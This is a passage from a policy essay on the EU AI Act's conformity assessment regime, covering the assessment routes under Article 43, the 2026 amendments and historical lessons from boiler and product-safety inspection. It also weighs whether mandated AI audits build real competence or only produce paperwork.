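# What earlier compliance mandates teach about building a credible AI conformity assessment industry

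## What conformity assessment is and what the EU AI Act requires

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. A laboratory does this when it pulls at a teddy bear's eyes to see whether they come off, and an auditor does it when reading through a factory's quality records. The practice is old, and most people who benefit from it, such as passengers in an inspected lift, never notice it.

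The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, extended conformity assessment to AI in 2024, though the first assessment duties begin only in December 2027. The requirement applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal class that includes software for ranking job applicants, face recognition at a distance and AI components in surgical robots. The provider is the firm that develops such a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It may not put the system on the EU market until the system has passed a conformity assessment. Other AI systems need no such assessment, and neither do general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, which the Act covers in a separate chapter.

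How large an industry the Act can create depends on who assesses the systems. For many of them, the provider does the assessment itself.

### From legal requirement to CE marking

The AI Act borrows its procedures from older product law, in particular the New Legislative Framework, a 2008 package that supplies common building blocks for the rules on toys, lifts, radio equipment and many other products. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) trace these origins in detail in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. All four work at Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system first-hand.

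The chain starts with a legal requirement, which lawmakers deliberately keep general. The requirements for high-risk AI are in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act (Chapter III, Section 2). They cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, which engineers cannot test for until someone decides what level is appropriate for a given use.

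Harmonised standards turn the law's general duty into specific criteria that a person can check. The European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the product meets whichever requirements the standard covers. Firms may ignore the standard, but they then have to show that the product complies without the help of that presumption.

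EU law allows for different degrees of outside involvement in checking a product. The 2008 framework contains eight procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, for lawmakers to choose from. Under module A, the manufacturer does all the checking itself. Under the stricter modules, an independent assessor examines a sample product, the design, or the firm's whole quality management system, meaning the written procedures the firm uses to control its own work.

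An independent assessor needs credentials of its own, which it usually gets through accreditation. Each country has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, which confirms that the assessor is competent and impartial. It applies different international standards to testing laboratories, inspection bodies, and auditors of management systems. For assessments under the AI Act's own third-party procedure, Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because the assessor has to study the system's technical documentation as well as audit the management around it.

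Even an accredited assessor can carry out legally required assessments only after a member state's notifying authority designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The assessor is then called a notified body. If it finds that a system complies, it issues a certificate. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other high-risk uses. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on most electrical goods in Europe.

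A provider that assesses itself issues its declaration of conformity without first obtaining a certificate. If a notified body took part in an assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE"; otherwise the marking is the same. Few buyers are likely to know to look for the number.

The last step is market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale, demand the paperwork and, if necessary, order a product off the market. Where the maker did its own assessment, these officials may be the first outsiders to check the product.

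### Why bring in an outsider

A company that buys software to sort CVs cannot tell by looking whether the software marks down applicants over fifty. It may not know after a year of use either, since it never learns how the rejected candidates would have done in the job. Economists call products whose quality buyers must take on trust, even after using them, credence goods. AI makes this problem worse. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a particular decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone unfairly lost a job or a public benefit.

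Regulators are hardly better placed to judge whether a product is safe. They have few staff and many products to watch, and the provider holds the documents they would need. They can't rely on the provider's own description, because careless and careful firms will both call their products safe. A careful firm therefore has trouble recovering what it spent on testing. An assessor with access to the documentation and no stake in the sale could tell careful firms from careless ones, which would help buyers, regulators and the careful firms themselves.

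But an assessor's work is also hard to observe, because a certificate based on three weeks of testing looks the same as one based on an afternoon's. The EU addresses this through accreditation and designation, in which public bodies vouch for the assessors who vouch for products. Whether public bodies can vouch for an assessor depends on how closely they examine its work. It also matters that EU law generally lets the assessed firm choose and pay its notified body, an arrangement known as the client-pays model.

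### The routes of Article 43

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is that it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The second is that it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. A provider can treat a system on this second list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database.

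The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out what follows for each group.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | A notified body, or the provider itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Employment, education, credit and the other Annex III uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the laws in Annex I, Section A (medical devices, lifts, toys and others) | Whoever the product law prescribes, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
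| AI in products under Annex I, Section B (vehicles, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery) | Left to the sector's own law | For machinery, 2 August 2028 |

Biometrics is the only Annex III use for which the Act foresees assessment by a notified body. A provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between assessing itself, which the Act calls internal control, and using a notified body. A provider must use a notified body if it applied a standard only in part, or if no standards exist and the Commission has not issued "common specifications". If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

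As things stand, every biometric provider would need an outside assessor. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had come out by that month, after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. That standard covers the provider's quality management system, which is a duty under Article 17. To assess itself, a biometric provider must have applied standards for a separate set of requirements, those in Articles 8 to 15. The existing standard therefore does not appear to make internal control possible, though later ones could.

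The category is also narrower than the word "biometrics" suggests. It covers remote identification, the sorting of people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, an online copy of the list, shows an exception for systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. This excludes face unlock on a phone and passport gates that compare a traveller with their passport photograph. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, so private assessors do not get that work either.

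**The other Annex III uses** all go through internal control, whether or not standards exist. The procedure in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* has only three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements. It then verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the system after sale match that documentation. A provider may pay an outside auditor to review its work, but Article 43 gives it no reason to, and the auditor's opinion would not replace the provider's own assessment.

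Article 43 empowers the Commission to move any of these uses to the notified-body procedure without new legislation. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But assessors have little reason to build that capacity for hiring or credit software while no law requires their services.

**AI in regulated products** follows the procedure of the relevant product law, such as the one for lifts or medical devices, with the AI Act's requirements added to what the assessor examines. The EU chose this design to spare manufacturers two parallel assessments of one product. Jacobs and colleagues mapped every procedure in these laws and documented a drawback, which is that the product law also determines whether the AI counts as high-risk. If a product does not need a third-party assessment under its own law, AI inside it does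 not count as high-risk, even if the AI performs a safety function. But those laws were written with conventional products in mind, and adding machine learning to a device can raise its risk well above what the drafters anticipated. The Act's preamble acknowledges that sectoral laws do not address AI-specific risks.

A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, whichever route the provider used. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial, so a system can keep learning after sale within the limits that the first assessment covered.

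### A hiring tool and a diagnostic device

CV-sorting software is one of the Commission's examples of high-risk AI. At a firm that sells it, engineers write the technical documentation, compliance staff make the three checks of Annex VI, a manager signs the declaration, and the firm affixes the CE marking. No one outside the firm has to examine the documentation before sale. New York City requires an independent bias audit for tools like this one, but the AI Act does not.

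Software that reads brain scans and flags suspected strokes belongs in class III, the highest risk class of EU medical device law, if doctors base decisions on its output and a wrong decision could kill the patient or do irreversible harm. A notified body has to assess it before sale. Under the AI Act, the same body will also consider how the provider chose its training data, how accurate and robust the model is, and how a radiologist can overrule it. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the Act adds or reinforces examinations of the quality management system and the technical documentation, followed by surveillance of the quality system.

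Both systems are high-risk and must give their users the same protections under Articles 8 to 15. But someone else will check the second provider's claims before its product reaches anyone, mostly because of the history of medical device regulation. Jacobs and colleagues observe that custom-made devices, unless they are class III implants, need no notified body. Custom-made diagnostic software could therefore inform life-and-death decisions and still fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, even though the CV sorter falls inside it.

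### A narrow market

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI, but it creates much less legal demand for third-party assessment than that requirement might suggest. The demand comes from three kinds of biometric system, excluding those for police and border authorities, and from AI in products that already needed assessment by a notified body for other reasons. None of it comes from hiring, lending, school admissions or exam scoring, the uses that dominate public argument about unfair algorithms.

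In 2026 the European Union added to the Act an official list of codes that authorities will use to define what each notified body may assess. The list follows the same pattern. Eleven codes stand for product laws and three for biometrics. Another eight describe technologies, from rule-based expert systems to generative AI and, under "emerging" technologies, agentic AI. These eight qualify the other codes and do not add new fields of application. The list has no code for employment or credit, so an assessor that wanted to become a notified body for hiring software would have no code to apply under.

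Most of this demand will also go to existing assessment firms. A maker of diagnostic software, for example, already has a contract with a notified body that audits it regularly, and the AI requirements will be added to those audits. Biometrics is the area where a new assessor could hope to find clients that don't already have one.

Standards can reduce demand for outside assessors, even though they give assessors something to assess against. A biometric provider may use internal control instead of an outside assessor once it can apply standards in full. Some product laws also let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under Article 43, a manufacturer of an AI-enabled product may use that option if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Demand for outside assessors may therefore be highest while the standards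 are missing, which is when their job is hardest to do well.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the so-called Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the Act's duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the regulation, lawmakers acknowledged that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment frameworks. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

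Many systems will be exempt for longer than that. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A firm with a CV sorter on sale in November 2027 might never need an assessment if it left the design unchanged. The effect of this exemption depends on how often providers rebuild their products, and AI providers tend to do so often.

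Other amendments deal with the supply of assessors. An assessor seeking designation under both a product law and the AI Act can now file a single application and go through one joint examination, if the product law allows it. An assessor already designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the result counts for all of those laws.

Existing notified bodies may also temporarily assess AI in the products they already handle, without an AI Act designation. This applies only to bodies whose earlier designation included a check against specific AI Act criteria, chiefly independence from providers and enough competent staff. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

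Recital 18, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so until late January 2028. The duties for AI in products begin about six months later, on 2 August 2028. If the recital governs, the stopgap will have expired before anyone is legally obliged to use it, and a body that applied on the last permitted day would need its designation within half a year to be ready in time. The article has no expiry date, only the deadline for applying, so a body with a pending application might be able to carry on. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and lawyers could argue for either reading.

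The European Union also rewrote Article 43's paragraph on products and called one of the changes a technical correction. Writing before the amendments, Jacobs and colleagues had found that several procedures in product law involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, although such a check is central to the AI Act's own procedures. The new wording closes this gap, at least on paper, by requiring an assessment of that system for high-risk AI in products and applying the Annex VII rules on later surveillance.

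The same paragraph now confirms that manufacturers do not have to choose a third-party procedure just because their product contains high-risk AI. This is hard to reconcile with the older condition that they may assess themselves only after applying standards for all the AI requirements, because those standards do not exist yet. The more likely reading is that manufacturers keep the option to assess themselves but cannot use it until the standards exist.

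The European Union moved machinery law from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, so Article 43 no longer applies to AI in industrial robots, presses or saws. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. That regulation already requires third-party assessment of safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Outside assessment will therefore continue in the sector, but under machinery law, and the market for bodies designated under the AI Act has lost a sizeable industrial sector.

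Two narrower definitions shrink the market further. AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product that needs third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk.

One amendment, by contrast, changes the client-pays model by separating the choice of assessor from payment, the only place in the Act where lawmakers did so. It covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. For these systems, the Commission's AI Office takes charge of any third-party assessment that Article 43 requires. The provider applies to the Commission, which appoints a notified body to act on its behalf and can remove it immediately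 if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it. Most AI in regulated products falls outside this rule, so it will apply to a small number of systems, mainly biometric ones.

People disagree about what mandates like this one produce. Some expect a competent profession to develop, because guaranteed demand will lead firms to hire and train assessors, and methods will improve with practice. Others expect mere paperwork, because assessors who depend on their clients for income have reason to certify them, and buyers cannot tell a thorough assessment from a perfunctory one. A third group thinks even an honest assessor cannot assess an AI system properly until there are agreed standards and tests, and that a mandate introduced before then will entrench weak methods.

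## The case that legal mandates build a competent assurance industry

The case that a mandate will create competent assessors starts with the upfront cost of becoming one. A firm that wants to assess AI has to hire engineers who could earn more building it, rent computing power, assemble test data and spend months developing methods before it earns any revenue. Few firms will do that if clients may never come. If the law requires assessments, a firm can estimate how many clients there will be and from what date, so it can hire in advance.

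The clients' fees then pay for training and laboratories. An assessor that has examined forty face recognition systems should know where such systems tend to go wrong, and once several assessors have seen the same problems, they can agree on how to test for them. Accreditation bodies turn away firms that can't do the work, while clients and regulators learn whose certificates are reliable. On this view, competence develops after the mandate, so an initial shortage of qualified assessors is no reason to delay the mandate.

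*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the growth of product-testing laboratories shows that "a large enough market demand for assessment can eventually produce qualified market ...". A few large firms dominate the business because they can spread the cost of accreditations, equipment and field engineers over many product types. A manufacturer would find the same expertise expensive to build for its own products alone. Start-ups still enter the business every year to test for unusual hazards in new kinds of product.

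Demand has to last long enough to repay the investment. When the EU postponed its first assessment duties by sixteen months, a firm that had hired staff for August 2026 was left paying them with no compulsory work to do. The next time lawmakers announce a date, assessors may wait to see whether it holds before hiring.

### Why voluntary demand falls short

Economic theory suggests that firms will buy assessments without a legal mandate if buyers notice a missing certificate and can tell a rigorous one from a lax one. The most careful firm buys an assessment to stand out, buyers grow suspicious of firms without one, the next most careful firm buys one too, and so on until only the worst firms hold out. If buyers can't make those distinctions, a firm with something to hide can skip the assessment, or buy an easy one, without losing sales.

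Frontier Economics, in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, found both supply and demand in Britain below their potential because of information asymmetries, positive externalities (benefits to people who don't pay for them), uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. If a bank commissions an audit of its credit model, rejected applicants may gain more from it than the bank does, and other banks that use the same supplier benefit without paying. The bank will weigh the fee only against its own gain. Coordination fails when buyers wait for a recognised kind of assessment to request and assessors wait for buyers.

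Some developers of the most advanced AI have even weaker incentives to submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues note that some, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise selling to businesses, so corporate customers have little leverage over them. Others may gain by cutting corners as they compete for profits that are years away. If only the careful developers submit to audits, they bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest, and one bad accident can damage the whole industry's reputation. Brundage and colleagues also find that commercial incentives brought many manufacturers into product testing, but it often took a legal requirement to bring in all of them.

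Firms sometimes ask for legal mandates themselves. American aviation leaders campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed air travel would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety rules.

### The argument for auditing frontier developers

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies building the most advanced general-purpose AI. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that nobody forces these companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules".

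Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a developer should not be the only one to check its own work. Its staff may share the same blind spots and not foresee how outsiders will use or abuse a system. They also work under pressure to release, which can lead a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes as evidence that outsiders help. Those tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the institutes are public bodies that don't depend on developers for their income, so their success supports outside testing in general more than a private market for it.

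The paper recommends that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, and it warns that demanding more audits than the market can supply encourages corner-cutting. AVERI has since gone further and endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

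AVERI does not sell audits, but some of its allies have a stake in the outcome. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, co-wrote the paper with staff of UL Solutions, a large product-testing company. Two more co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer that writes its own standards for AI. Audits would check compliance with those standards. Kahn reports that the insurer also donated to AVERI.

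### The testing industry and the British government

The TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, cites evidence from consumer goods. In 2022 it bought 120 electrical products in seven EU countries and had an accredited laboratory test them. *Consumer Goods in the EU*, a summary by BMTA, a British association of testing laboratories, reports that 85 of the 120 failed the relevant standards. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) adds that the study covered goods whose makers had declared them compliant without third-party assessment.

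A failure rate of 71 per cent is alarming, but it can show what third-party assessment adds only if it is compared with the rate for similar products that had been through it. The association that paid for the test also represents the companies that sell these assessments. Its better argument is the cost of the alternative. OSHA (2010), the American workplace safety regulator, noted that authorities who accept suppliers' own declarations need a system for auditing manufacturers and taking enforcement action against them. Taxpayers fund such a system, whereas manufacturers pay for third-party assessment.

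On AI, the association has defended the rules that open self-assessment to outside scrutiny. When the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty for providers that judge their own systems not to be high-risk, TIC Council (2025) supported simplification in general but objected to this change. The duty remained in place. Some in the industry also worry about the quality of assessments. TÜV AUSTRIA's *The EU AI Act is in force* (2024) warned against certifying high-risk AI based on "paper audits" and said that an assessment must cover how the system functions and performs. The company, which sells such assessments, added that clients had found the cost and time acceptable.

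The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "assurance" for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted, which is much broader than conformity assessment. It counts more than 524 companies active in the British market in 2024, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the inputs they bought). The roadmap says gross value added could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would take growth of about 30 per cent a year. Frontier Economics estimated £6.53 billion if growth continued at the pace of the previous five years, which works out at about 18 per cent a year.

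These figures provide little information about assessors. Third-party firms are only a small part of the market, and the roadmap acknowledges that the quality of what is on sale is "currently unclear". None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could do harm. The government published all this as part of a plan for economic growth, which counts a large assurance sector as a success whether or not it makes AI safer.

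Britain's plan also tries to build the profession without obliging anyone to buy its services. To raise quality, officials considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. They chose to begin with individuals because they judged the market too immature for the other two, and feared that certifying processes now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. A consortium is to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund will support new assurance methods. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the work on professionalisation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals.

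If the demand argument is right, Britain should find it hard to build a strong body of independent assessors on this groundwork unless it later requires firms to use them.

### Boilers, fires and insurers

Competent industries for assessing dangerous technology have emerged before. In the mid-nineteenth century, steam boilers often burst, and people disagreed about why. Some blamed mysterious gases or fate, while others suspected corroded plates, poor iron and excess pressure, all of which an inspector could look for.

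The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, bet its own money on the second explanation. Its engineers examined boilers, and the company insured the sound ones and reinspected them regularly. It could refuse cover to owners who ignored the engineers' advice. The company paid when an insured boiler blew up, so careless inspections cost it money. It also had reason to learn from every explosion, including those of boilers it had never inspected. From 1867 it published accounts of explosions in its journal, *The Locomotive*, and it drew up specifications for safer boilers.

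Legal compulsion came much later, after a 1905 boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted binding boiler rules two years later. American mechanical engineers first issued a national code in 1915, and many states came to accept inspections by insurers' engineers in place of their own. Boiler explosions eventually became rare, though partly because of better steel and designs. Insurers had built a competent inspection industry forty years before Massachusetts made its rules, so in America the mandate spread competence that already existed.

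Germany is a better example for those who favour mandates. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, boiler owners in Baden formed an association in 1866 to inspect and insure their boilers, and owners elsewhere set up similar ones. Prussia already required regular inspections by state officials. In the early 1870s it exempted boilers that an association inspected, which gave owners a strong reason to join. The associations gradually took on lifts, electrical equipment and motor vehicles, and in the twentieth century they became the *Technische Überwachungsvereine* (technical inspection associations), or TÜVs. Insurance played a smaller part than in Hartford, but the engineers worked for an association of owners who all wanted fewer explosions, and the state could end the exemption if the engineers inspected badly.

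Fire insurers created the third of these institutions. They worried about the electrical wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, and an engineer named William Henry Merrill came to inspect it. Merrill opened a testing laboratory the next year with a little money from insurers, and it became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. The insurers wanted to know which wires and fittings could start fires in the buildings they covered, and manufacturers submitted products because insurers and city inspectors asked for proof of testing. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money. Brundage and colleagues report that the UL mark now goes on 22 billion products a year.

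In 1838 the US Congress required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected, which created steady demand for inspections but did not produce competent ones. Judges appointed the inspectors, owners paid them a flat fee for each certificate, and the law prescribed no particular test. Unlike the insurers, these inspectors lost nothing if a boiler they had passed exploded. Steamboats kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress replaced the scheme with salaried federal inspectors, pressure limits and compulsory hydrostatic tests, in which inspectors fill the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds.

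### What the argument has to assume about AI

The insurers took care because they had to pay for the losses they failed to prevent. Suppose a thorough inspection costs *c* more than a superficial one and reduces by *q* the chance that the inspector must pay for a loss of *L*. Thoroughness then saves the inspector money whenever *c* is less than *q* × *L*. If a thorough inspection costs an extra $20 and the policy covers $10,000, the insurer gains as long as thoroughness prevents more than one explosion in every 500 inspections. The steamboat inspectors had to pay almost nothing after an explosion, so *L* was close to zero and no value of *q* would have made thoroughness worth the expense.

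With AI, *q* can be small even when failures are common, because a failure has no consequences for the assessor unless someone notices it and traces it to something the assessment should have caught. A boiler explosion is obvious, and the wreckage often shows which plate failed. But an applicant wrongly rejected by a CV sorter usually learns only that someone else got the job. If nobody discovers the failure, the assessor can't learn from it either, so it may be no better at the work after a thousand such assessments than after ten.

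*L*, what an auditor owes for a wrong conclusion, is also a problem. Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, and that fear of lawsuits may lead them to turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. They propose carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practice. This would keep auditors in the market, but every reduction in *L* also gives them less reason to be thorough. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and want no gap in which neither developer nor auditor is liable.

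Insurers could again supply the missing money and discipline. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to cyber insurance, where insurers lower premiums for firms with good security and refuse cover to some with poor security. They explain that AI is harder to insure because insurers can't easily see inside the systems and courts haven't settled who is liable for what. Many businesses also rely on the same few underlying models, so one fault could trigger claims from all of them at once, but insurance depends on most policyholders not claiming in the same year.

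Insurers also need data to price the risk, and Brundage and colleagues observe that early cyber insurance struggled until standardised security assessments supplied it. AI insurers may likewise need good audits before they can price policies, yet the argument relies on insurers to make those audits good. Hartford's founders avoided this problem by doing the inspections themselves, and an AI insurer could try the same. Even then, it would care only about losses it had agreed to cover. A biased hiring tool that never leads to a lawsuit would cost it nothing. Insurers also pay only up to a policy limit, so a catastrophe far beyond that limit would cost them no more than an accident that just reached it. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

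The demand argument is therefore stronger for some AI systems than others. If software misses a stroke, later scans and the patient's condition will often reveal the mistake, and the hospital can check what the software reported. The notified body that certified the software could then learn from the error, and might have to pay damages if the law made it liable.

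## The case that mandated private assessment yields paperwork

When failures stay hidden, as they often do with hiring software, nobody can judge assessors by their results, so assessors will compete on price, speed and the neatness of their reports. Sceptics expect a mandate in such a field to produce many assessors and certificates but have little effect on the software.

### How checking drifts towards records

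The best-known version of this suspicion comes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who watched auditing spread through Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argued that people were asking auditors for more assurance than auditors knew how to produce. An auditor cannot sit in on every lesson or repeat every operation, but can ask whether the school or hospital has a system for controlling its own quality. Such a system leaves records, so the auditor checks those, and the organisation responds by getting better at keeping them.

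It matters whether CV-sorting software marks down applicants over fifty. To test for this, an assessor needs sample applications, an agreed view of who deserved an interview, and time. An assessor can confirm in an afternoon that the provider has a written procedure for examining bias, with a named owner and a dated signature, and one in a hurry can stop there without running the test.

Power describes two ways audits go wrong for the audited organisation. Sometimes a small department deals with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit changes nothing. In other cases, the audit leads staff to neglect valuable work that leaves no record in favour of work that does.

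The AI Act is more likely to produce the first of these outcomes than the second. Under internal control, the provider works from its own procedures and documents. Notified bodies can go further, because Annex VII requires them to run their own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, and allows them access to the model itself as a last resort. But they may not use these powers when working for a fixed fee.

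### From a legal duty to a file for sale

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman finds a similar substitution in American civil rights law and traces how judges came to accept it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to guess what compliance involved. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with anti-discrimination policies, training, diversity officers and complaint procedures, which spread from firm to firm until any respectable employer was expected to have them. Some of these did good, but an employer could also have a policy it never enforced or a complaints board that rejected every complaint.

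When employees sued, employers pointed to these structures, and judges often took their presence as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the structures that regulated organisations build in response to a law end up determining what it requires in practice.

For mandated assessment to turn into paperwork, the law must be vague, there must be no clear measure of results, and professionals must interpret the law for everyone else. High-risk AI meets all three conditions. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, few people agree on how to measure fairness in hiring, and most providers will rely on consultants to tell them what the Act requires.

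Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found the same thing in privacy law after interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software. Many privacy officers sincerely wanted to protect users, but they had to show employers and regulators evidence of their work, and training sessions, audits and paper trails are easy to show. In earlier interviews, Waldman had found that engineers made privacy decisions case by case and often put speed first, so a company could have thorough privacy records without having changed its product.

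Once a file is enough to satisfy a regulator, other firms will offer to produce it. A supplier can sell one template to hundreds of clients, charging each less than they would pay to hire someone who understands the law. ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection* warns that vendors without legal expertise make legal judgements this way and hide them in code, where the client is unlikely to question them.

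AI compliance already has such suppliers. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 tools that offer to tell a firm where it stands under the Act. They studied 12 closely, one of which drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. They then ran six invented cases, including a spam filter and a CV sorter, through eight of the tools and read the 48 resulting reports. Most reports gave a risk class, but many did not establish whether the firm provided the AI system or only used it, although providers and users have very different duties. The tools covered data governance, robustness and cybersecurity less well than risk classes, and their advice often repeated the legal duty without giving next steps.

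Tao and colleagues fear "a false sense of compliance". Their study can't show how common this is, because they did not track what real users did with the reports. The checkers are also free tools for early orientation, and nobody can get a CE marking from one. But several of their suppliers also sell legal advice or governance software, so they may still gain customers from a confusing free report.

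### Standards committees and fundamental rights

Some legal scholars object less to the assessors than to the rules they will apply. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write harmonised standards, as arguably the draft's most important actors, although the draft never mentions them. Because following a standard is cheaper and safer than going without one, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the real rule-making to happen in standards committees.

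Large companies can afford to send engineers to standards committees for years. Consumer groups struggle to take part, and most people whom a hiring tool might reject have never heard of the committees. The European Parliament cannot veto the standards these committees write. Yet even an ordinary safety standard involves a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, and a standard on discrimination involves more judgements of this kind.

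Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were equally struck by how little the draft used outside assessors. They noted that if every provider assesses itself, nobody outside the firms learns which rules fail in practice, a drawback that critics of private assessors tend to overlook. Notified bodies visit many firms and can report such failures to regulators and standards writers, though they may also use that access to argue for cheaper, less rigorous audits.

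Scholars who distrust private assessors and scholars who distrust self-assessment often write as if they were on the same side. But lawmakers who remove private assessors without replacing them with inspectors leave only self-assessment.

Another objection is that the Act treats rights as a matter of product safety, which even good standards would not change. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) called "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". This method works for a lift because engineers can count failures and agree on a tolerable number. Respect for rights is harder to assess this way because it depends more on context. For example, EU law allows an employer to disadvantage older applicants if it has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, so whether the treatment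 is lawful depends on the job, the employer's reasons and the alternatives.

Suppose tests show that the CV sorter shortlists 12 per cent of applicants under fifty and 7 per cent of those over fifty. No test method can determine whether that gap is lawful, but European standards are supposed to contain objectively verifiable requirements. The easiest way for the committee to comply would be to require the provider to choose a fairness measure, explain the choice and record the result. An assessor could then verify every step even though no one had decided whether the tool discriminates.

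Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, conclude that the EU uses the language of rights as cover for managing risk. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue more conditionally that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it ignores how differently the two bodies of law work. The conditional claim seems right. A lawyer bringing an age discrimination case would find the figures of 12 and 7 per cent very useful, and without compulsory testing nobody might have produced them. The danger is that people may treat the certificate as a ruling on whether the tool is lawful.

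The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the draft Act gave almost no role to the people AI affects. The final Act lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, but a rejected applicant would first have to suspect the software.

### What went wrong at Facebook

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a firm uses a weak audit to make a bad practice look respectable. This is easy to do because the word "audit" is used so loosely. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as "muddled and imprecise", and a firm that filled in a questionnaire about itself can say it had an AI audit just as truthfully as one that gave outsiders access to its model.

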